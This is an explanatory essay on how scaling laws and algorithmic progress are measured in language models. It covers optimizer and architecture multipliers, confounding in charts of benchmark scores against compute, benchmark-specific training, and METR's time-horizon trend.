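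The disagreement is over a small vertical gap. At γ = 0.15, a multiplier of 1.4 lowers reducible loss by 4.9 percent, and a multiplier of 1.1 lowers it by 1.4 percent. The two results may be compatible, because Wen's figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, while Qiu's team used the standard 20 tokens per parameter. Qiu's experiments show that poor tuning can cause a multiplier to shrink, so a decline over one order of magnitude in model size is weak evidence that a method fails at scale. Neither team tested models close in size to current leading models.

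Volkova's team found that a simple shift described its runs better than separate slopes. The team gave all five optimizers AdamW's exponents and floor, and let each one multiply the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text by its own constants. Fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, this version predicted the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of the separate fits. The slopes may still differ, but the runs contained too little information to estimate different ones reliably.

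The multiplier for effective parameters stayed close to 1 in these fits, so the benefit came mainly from learning more per token. The size of that benefit depended on the model design and dataset. Muon multiplied the effective amount of text by 2.08 in one combination and by 1.41 in another. The multiplier also depended on the unit on the horizontal axis. SOAP's was 2.57 for text but only 1.44 for running time, partly because each of its steps takes longer.

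An optimizer could still change the slope in principle. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) studies a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. On data meant to resemble natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with plain gradient descent, 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon. But gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, so part of the difference may come from larger models not finishing their training. Ramani and Jain did not test language models, and they note that Wen's results suggest any change in slope may weaken at larger scales.

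### From LSTMs to transformers

Early evidence suggested that better designs shift the curve without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies, including 2017 work by Joel Hestness's team, that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers. The main exception was the transformer, which replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. In 2020, Kaplan's team found that LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, which had more context.

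Gundlach's team measured the difference in slope by training both designs on web text. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. With a floor of 1.9 nats subtracted, the fitted lines were

transformer: R = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: R = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The table applies these lines to several budgets. The multiplier shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer.

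| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's reducible loss | LSTM's reducible loss | Gap (nats) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 0.56 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 1.83 | 2.47 | 0.64 | 90 |
| 10^20 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 0.62 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 3,200 |

The vertical gap in loss is the same in the first and last rows, but the multiplier grows more than 200-fold. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the transformer's advantage had stopped growing.

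Most of the table is extrapolation, however. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformers in the experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so only the first row lies within the tested range. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's central estimate of the total gain from all the innovations it studied was 3,360. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction gave a range of 485 to 35,860 when the team held the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP constant, and 17 to 2.16 million when it instead held the constant A fixed, which makes the lines pivot at 1 FLOP.

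The LSTM baseline is another weak point. The team tuned both designs the same way, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might steepen the LSTM's line. On the other hand, the experiment used passages of only 128 tokens, which leaves out the long contexts where transformers should do best. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than any figure for large budgets.

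A single figure for the transformer's gain doesn't show this dependence on compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used past results for 230 models to estimate a gain of about sevenfold, while Gundlach's team quotes a 60-fold gain from the same work. The curve in Gundlach's experiment passes through both values, at different compute budgets.

The later changes to the transformer, by contrast, had little effect on the slope. A version with four components restored to their older forms had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one, a difference the team considered negligible. Replacing AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent also made little difference to the slope.

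Gains can grow with compute even when neither method follows a simple power law. Gundlach's team assumed the published Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated the compute multiplier from choosing model size by Chinchilla's rule instead of Kaplan's. Their formula gives a multiplier of 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. Researchers comparing the two rules near 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference and might have dropped Chinchilla's, which is better at larger scales.

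### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of its blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters for the same amount of computation. Gundlach's team did not test this design but assumed a constant multiplier of 2 for it.

Other evidence suggests that the multiplier grows. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models rises as a power of compute, and also rises when each token uses a smaller share of the experts. For a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts per token, their formula predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

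To check the prediction, they trained an MoE model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The MoE model ended with a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on a set of tasks. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that budget, but one pair of models can't confirm that the gain keeps growing. They also modelled loss as a power law without a floor, which makes long extrapolations less reliable.

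Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites a second study that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The estimated gains differ widely in size, but both grow with compute. Either pattern is theoretically possible, since *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants.

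A gain can also shrink for reasons unrelated to tuning. The Forethought article describes a study in which removing low-quality text from the training data helped at small compute budgets but less as compute grew. With enough compute, using all the text was best. A developer who tested this filter only on small models would adopt it for a large run that might do better without it. Conversely, a method that does slightly worse in small tests may be the better choice for a large run.

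### Ord's claim about scaling behaviour

Ord's description fits many of these innovations. The four later changes to the transformer barely affected its slope, and a constant shift describes the optimizer results about as well as the data allow. Ord's description does not fit the Chinchilla rule, probably does not fit MoE models, and does not fit the move from LSTMs to transformers. With Gundlach's exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and 1,700 times for a transformer. In Ord's terms, the compute needed grows as roughly the 15th power of the improvement for an LSTM and the 11th for a transformer.

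Algorithmic progress has sometimes changed how loss scales with compute, and by some estimates those changes account for most of the gain. Gundlach's team attributes a factor of about 1,300 in the 3,360-fold total to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together. The compute a transformer needs to lower loss still rises very steeply, as an 11th power.

### Measuring a gain that depends on scale

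When the slopes differ, the multiplier depends on which model's budget is held fixed. On Gundlach's lines, an LSTM would need 3,200 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP. But an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP uses only about 340 times as much compute as a transformer would need to match it. Both figures are correct, so a chart or headline that gives only one should state which model had the 10^22 FLOP budget.

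The measured gain also depends on the baseline. If MoE models have a constant twofold gain over dense transformers, as Gundlach assumes, their advantage over LSTMs still grows with scale. Someone who compared ever larger MoE models with LSTMs would report continuing algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything new, because the extra gain would come entirely from using an existing method with more compute.

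Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what scale-dependent gains mean for forecasts in which AI rapidly improves its own software while hardware stays fixed. If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, they overstate how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which MoE has an efficiency multiplier of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

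In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain seems to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could train another model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

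Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice, guessing that companies compare each new model with fairly recent methods. In the invented MoE example, if the multiplier grows as a power of compute between the two points, tripling the compute raises it by only about 13 percent, while a thousandfold increase more than doubles it. The bias can therefore be much larger in comparisons over many years, such as those with LSTMs, than in comparisons with last year's methods. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate the gain both ways.

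## Scatter plots of many models against training compute

People often use the term "scaling law" for charts that plot test scores against training compute for many developers' models, although the models do not share a recipe. The chart-maker looks up or estimates each published model's compute and fits a line or S-curve, which seems to show how much a tenfold increase in compute raises scores. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) presents a typical example from Epoch AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little or no better than chance. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

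These figures describe the models on the chart. They don't show that ten times the compute would have raised any one model's score by 12 or 17 points, because the models with more compute also tended to be newer, with better data, more training after pretraining and more tuning to the benchmarks.

### One set of models, several slopes

Suppose developers have invented three recipes, one after another. Under each recipe, ten times the compute adds 5 points to a model's score. At the same compute, each new recipe scores 10 points higher than the previous one. The table shows the scores of nine possible models.

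| Recipe | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Third | 50 | 55 | 60 |

Each generation's flagship uses ten times the compute of the last, so the flagships score 30, 45 and 60. A line through these scores rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, three times the effect of compute alone. If a developer kept the third recipe and used ten times the compute, the line would predict a score of 75, but the model would score 65. Reaching 75 with that recipe would take a thousand times the third flagship's compute.

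Readers cannot detect the mistake from the flagships' scores alone, because those scores fit perfectly whether all 15 points are credited to compute or to the recipes. Adding one smaller third-generation model would expose the mistake, because that model would score 55 at 10^24 FLOP, only 5 points below the flagship.

The error can also make compute look less useful than it is. If the first recipe's only model used 10^25 FLOP, the second's used 10^24 and the third's used 10^23, the scores would be 40, 45 and 50. The line would fall by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a reader might conclude that compute had stopped helping. Real models can form the same pattern. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42 percent on GPQA Diamond with about 10^24 FLOP. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33 percent with roughly twenty times as much.

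Both errors follow from one formula:

fitted slope = a + b × g

Here a is the effect of ten times the compute, b is the effect of a new recipe, and g is how many generations the recipe advances, on average, for each tenfold increase in compute among the plotted models. For the flagships, the slope is 5 + 10 × 1 = 15. For the shrinking models, it is 5 + 10 × (−1) = −5. Statisticians call this confounding, because the recipe is a second cause that changes along with compute. If the chart included all nine models, g would be zero and the slope would be 5, the true effect of compute.

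### Which models get plotted

Choosing models by their scores also distorts the trend. If the chart included only models scoring at least 50, four of the nine would remain, and the best-fitting line would rise by just 2.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. Small models would reach the cutoff only with the best recipe, while large ones could reach it with an older recipe, so compute would seem less useful than it is.

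A chart of record-holders has the opposite weakness. It includes only models that beat the previous record, so it leaves out large models that performed disappointingly or that their developers decided not to release.

Missing data also affects which models appear in a plot. Denain's trends leave out many of the strongest models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them. Epoch AI said in the discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that it tests leading models first, so its coverage of small ones is patchier. Small models would help separate the effect of compute from that of the training recipe.

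The range of models also affects the strength of a correlation. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks tend to be higher when the models span many years, because models far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test. Likewise, a chart running from GPT-2 to a current model will show a strong correlation with compute, even if compute does little to predict which of this year's models is best.

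### Errors in the compute estimates

A chart-maker can usually estimate an open model's training compute by applying the 6ND rule to published figures, but closed models require guesswork. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Epoch used a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters and allowed for a tenfold error either way. It estimated Mistral Large's compute from a reported budget of about €20 million and an assumed hourly price for chips. Its 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

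Random errors of this kind spread the points sideways and flatten the fitted line. Suppose the models' true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of half an order. The fitted slope is then 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80 percent, of what it would be with exact figures. Inferring a model's compute from its ability would have the opposite effect, because it would build the expected correlation into the data. Epoch notes that GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4 but leaves GPT-4o's compute blank.

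It can also be unclear how much compute to attribute to a model. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, in this case Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch points out that Flash's training implicitly includes Pro's compute. Counting only Flash's own training run would make Flash look remarkably efficient.

### Owen's forecasts

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well such charts predict scores. He fitted S-curves to published results from eleven model families, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. When he forecast scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall BIG-Bench Hard score, but 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Scores on individual tasks are equally erratic when plotted against loss.

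With an average error of 6 points, compute was a useful predictor for the models of that period. This error does not measure how much of the improvement came from compute, because compute can predict performance well when other causes of improvement rise along with it. Owen also fitted one curve to model families that may have differed in how efficiently they used compute.

### Observational scaling laws

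Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to fix this by giving each family its own efficiency. They assume that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on all tasks, and that families differ only in how they turn compute into those abilities:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of a task score = w · S + v

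S is a short list of abilities. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family, while w and v are specific to each task and are the same for every family. Taking the log-odds of a score y, ln(y/(1 − y)), turns an S-curve into a straight line.

The team measured the abilities from the scores of 77 models in 21 families on standard benchmarks, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first combination, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

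In the main test, the team fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, predictions based on abilities were far more accurate than predictions based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also registered their predictions before checking them against 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions extrapolated well to these too.

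This is strong evidence that scores on some tests predict scores on others, but much weaker evidence about how more compute will affect scores, because the inputs are a model's own benchmark scores. For a new recipe, nobody knows θ and ν until someone has trained several models with it. The method also doesn't account for leaks of test questions into training data, and errors in the compute figures carry over into its results. For example, Microsoft's Phi models looked unusually efficient, probably because the count left out the compute used by other models to write Phi's training text.

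Losses show similar differences between model families. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 models and found that all five constants of the Chinchilla formula often differed greatly from family to family. Borrowing the constants for model size from another family still sometimes worked. Using checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, this method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent, but its errors for the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, were between 15 and 37 percent.

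### A joint scale across benchmarks

Saturated tests cause a separate problem. Strong models bunch together near a benchmark's maximum, so the curve flattens whether or not compute still helps, and weak ones bunch together near the bottom. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

log-odds of score = s × (ability − difficulty)

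The fit gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, s. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the fit can compare a model tested only on old, easy benchmarks with one tested only on new, hard ones. The fit doesn't use compute or dates. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. Owen had the same problem forecasting scores before the steep part of an S-curve.

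On this scale, ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute within three Meta model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each trained with one recipe, rather than from that line. They got an average of about 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If their training compute grew fourfold a year, a line through them would rise by about 0.9 units per tenfold increase, more than twice the slope within the Llama families. The confounding in real charts may therefore be nearly as large as in the invented example.

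The size of the gap is uncertain. The Llama 3.1 models had a much shallower slope than the two older families, and the team could not explain why. The team's central estimate was that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, but the range across the three families was from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a version with 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models. *Our latest work* reports that it switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The index keeps each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. Anyone who plots the index against training compute therefore credits training with some gains that came from compute used to answer questions.

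A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. In the 2025 study, Claude models did better than expected from their overall ability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

### Separating compute from date and developer

With enough models, a regression can estimate the effects of compute, release date and developer together. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a regression to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which takes a model from 50 to 69 percent, but only from 90 to 95 percent.

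Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores. Even after the team accounted for period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. By the team's formula, that gap is enough to raise a score from 40 to 70 percent with the same compute. Many of the 809 points also represent fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so they are less independent than they look.

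The results at the frontier support a more literal reading of the charts. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The regression divides this change as follows.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute, up about 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Advantages of the developer | +0.3 |
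| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier. That conclusion depends on the coefficient of 0.79, which comes mostly from smaller models. For only the larger half of the models from major developers, the team found a coefficient of 0.47. Compute would then account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 rise, which is still the largest share but no longer all of it. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, though the broad pattern held when the team removed all models with estimates from that source.

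### Training for the test

Some of the apparent improvement in training recipes may be better preparation for the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, in which a model is trained on the actual test questions. Developers may include exam-style questions in the pretraining text, or choose the text that gives the best benchmark scores. These practices are legitimate, but they became more common from late 2023, so newer models are more likely to have been trained this way.

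The team compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same material for each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

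Two checks support this explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 points on GSM8K, which nearly matches the gap between old and new models. The team also changed the format of the questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question, and newer models had almost no advantage in this format. When the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points, respectively. Switching MMLU to the continuation format cut their lead to less than a point. So the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

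The adjustment also made recent progress look smaller. On a plot of the best score at each level of compute, the area gained since November 2023 shrank about sixfold. For the Pythia models, the adjustment revealed a benefit from scaling. They had all scored around chance, but after fine-tuning they followed much the same upward trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

These results cast doubt on some estimates of algorithmic progress. Mertens's team found that shared methods had made compute 7.5 times as effective, but it measured this on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, so some of the gain may be test preparation. The doubt is limited, though, because extensive fine-tuning might hide real differences between models by teaching them all the same skill. Many newer models were also smaller, so they took less compute to run than the older ones they matched.

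### Forecasts and interventions

A scatter plot is a fair description of the models on it. It can also support a forecast, if the forecaster expects everything that has risen with compute to keep rising with it. In the invented example, the line correctly predicts 75 for the next flagship if the developer has a fourth recipe as well as ten times the compute.

The line gives wrong predictions when only compute or only the recipe changes. If a chip shortage held compute at 10^25 FLOP, the line would predict that the score stays at 60, but a fourth recipe would raise it to 70. Investors asking what a larger budget will buy and governments asking what a limit on compute would prevent need to know the effect of compute alone.

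The same caution applies to *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a post that plots METR's time horizons against Epoch's compute estimates. The title needs its "kind of" because the models with more compute also came later and used better methods. The fivefold figure works as a forecast only if methods keep improving in step with compute.

Reasoning models have already disturbed that relationship, because they improved scores by generating more reasoning before answering, which a count of pretraining compute does not capture. Mertens and colleagues left ten of these models out of their main analysis for this reason. With those models included, compute was still the largest factor in frontier progress, but it explained less of it.

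## Scaling curves for one recipe and trend lines over time

A scaling curve shows how much one recipe gains from ten times the compute, while a trend line over time shows how much the best available models improve in a year. The yearly figure also depends on how fast companies add compute and how fast researchers improve the recipe, so it can fall while the scaling law holds exactly, or rise without any improvement in returns to compute.

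### Yearly progress as a product

Let G be the gain in some measure of ability from ten times as much effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods). Let c be the factor by which physical compute grows in a year, and e the factor by which efficiency grows. If G is constant,

yearly gain = G × log₁₀(c × e)

Epoch AI's long-run estimates are about 4 for c and 3 for e. At those rates, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. If G is 10 points on some test, the best score rises by 10.8 points a year. If a shortage of chips or money then cuts c to 2, effective compute grows sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude, and the score rises by 7.8 points. Progress has slowed by 28 percent, although the scaling law is unchanged. If compute stopped growing altogether, better methods alone would still add 4.8 points a year.

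The value of e is much less certain than that of c. The study that put 179 models on one scale had a central estimate of a sixfold gain per year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. The table shows the same calculation for those values.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute, c = 4 | Effective compute, c = 2 | Slowdown in yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 2× | 50% |
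| 3× | 12× | 6× | 28% |
| 6× | 24× | 12× | 22% |
| 50× | 200× | 100× | 13% |

The cut lowers the total by about 3 points a year in every row, which is a smaller share of the total when methods improve quickly. The real slowdown would probably be larger than the table shows, because slower growth in compute would also reduce e. Researchers test new methods on the same chips, and some methods help more at larger scale.

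Solving the formula for e shows where estimates of e come from and why they vary so much. On that same scale, leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and ten times the compute added 0.39 units within one recipe. Effective compute must therefore have grown by a factor of 10^(0.55/0.39), or about 26, a year. Physical compute grew by a factor of 4 a year, which leaves a factor of a little over 6 for efficiency. If ten times the compute had added 0.5 units instead, the efficiency factor would have been about 3.

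### Moore's law and Wright's law

Engineers have long had the same two kinds of law for the cost of technology. Moore's law relates progress to the calendar. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright related it to production, observing that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles:

cost = a · X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative production. With w = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. If production doubles every year, the cost falls by 20 percent a year, and a chart of cost against time looks like Moore's law. If production slows to doubling every two years, the yearly fall drops to about 11 percent, but Wright's law still holds.

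A scaling law resembles Wright's law because its input is a resource, while a trend in leading models resembles Moore's law because its input is time. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, past data fit both equally well. Their forecasts differ only when that rate changes.

### The reported wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that new models at leading laboratories were improving less than their developers had hoped. Many commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall, and Sam Altman replied that "there is no wall". Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which by outside estimates used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 scored 71 percent on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 37 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 54 and 9 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model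 trained to reason at length before answering, scored 80 and 87 percent.

The reports of disappointing products described how well the models did their work, and did not compare measured losses with predicted ones. People who concluded from them that scaling had hit a wall were assuming that the scaling law was failing. They also expected too much from the compute involved. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 70-fold increase in compute, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, roughly halves the reducible loss, while a tenfold increase cuts it by a third. GPT-4 had also benefited from better methods, which a chart of compute alone leaves out.

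The opposite reading was also incomplete. A falling loss curve does not guarantee that a company can afford the next run, that it has enough new text, or that users will notice the difference. Altman was right that progress would continue, but much of it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the old pretraining curves do not describe. Even a correct forecast of 2025 scores from those curves would have been right for the wrong reason.

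Pretraining also kept improving. OpenAI's loss on its own code fell seven times as fast after early 2026 as in the previous four years, according to the METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham.

The change of recipe also led some people to expect too much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump to a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, but there had been no very large jump.

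### Stacked S-curves

Ord suggests that long trends of this kind may consist of a series of S-curves. Each method of scaling brings slow gains at first, then faster ones, and then levels off as another method takes over. The table gives an invented example in which three methods each add 10 points to a score, two years apart.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
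| 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 28.8 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 29.8 |

The total rises by about 5 points a year until year 5 and by 4 points in year 6. It rises by only 1 point in year 7 because nobody has found a fourth method. In year 4, the total would still look like a straight line, with no sign of the coming slowdown. Someone looking only at the first method would have concluded in year 3 that progress had stalled, just as the second method was growing fastest.

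In a February 2026 discussion with readers that he hosted with Tremlett, Ord applied this to AI. He thought that adding chips was becoming less effective at producing practical gains from pretraining, even if the official scaling laws continued to hold, and that the same would happen with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In his view, developers could raise the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that of pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. New methods might then appear, but nobody could rely on them arriving in time. Ord guessed that scaling's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve.

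The commenter Ben West asked whether straight-line progress to the end of 2026 would be evidence that developers had found a new S-curve. Ord replied that he expected a bit of slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing only from 2027. He added that time horizons might keep rising anyway, because developers could spend more on each answer and the chart does not adjust for cost. Horizons have since risen faster than before, which counts against the slight slowing he expected in 2026, but his main forecast, of appreciable slowing from 2027, is still open.

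### What METR's chart measures

The time-horizon chart has become the best-known picture of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople repost screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But the chart covers a narrower range of work. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the version METR used until May 2026 was based on 228 tasks related to software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scored the answer.

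METR first timed people. Typically about four engineers attempted a task, and the geometric mean of the successful times became its "human time". For 29 percent of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. Each AI then attempted the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time, and α and β are constants for that AI. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β). METR plots this horizon against the model's release date. The fit uses neither training compute nor release date, so the straight line on the chart describes a trend across successive models and does not directly measure returns to compute.

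People often mistake the horizon for the time an AI spends working, which the method doesn't take into account. They also often assume that the AI reliably succeeds on any task shorter than the horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's 80 percent horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. On a curve through those two points, GPT-5 succeeds on 94 percent of five-minute tasks and 26 percent of eight-hour tasks.

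An AI with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed on all its attempts at some tasks and fail on all its attempts at others, rather than having an even chance on each. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and every attempt were independent, that horizon would be nearly 8 times shorter for an AI with GPT-5's curve. Repeating a failed attempt therefore helps less than the 50 percent figure suggests, and an AI that has completed a task once is fairly likely to complete it again.

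### Equal distances on the vertical axis

Each doubling of the horizon takes up the same height on the chart, but it may not be the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the later growth was across the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes.

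*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the objection to claims that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall. Such claims need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and no such scale exists for ability. For example, the same models' time horizons grow exponentially when measured in minutes, while their scores on Epoch AI's index rise by a roughly constant amount each year. Both descriptions are fair, and neither proves that the underlying ability is accelerating.

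The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast horizons grow than of how long they are. The growth rate could still be biased if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated the human times for the longest tasks.

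### The rate in November 2026

METR's latest results come from harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The table converts this doubling time and Greenblatt's earlier figures into growth per year.

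| Period | Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR's November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10× |

Small differences in the doubling time greatly change a forecast. Starting from 27 hours, a year of growth at the newest rate would give about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, while a year at the historical rate would give 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

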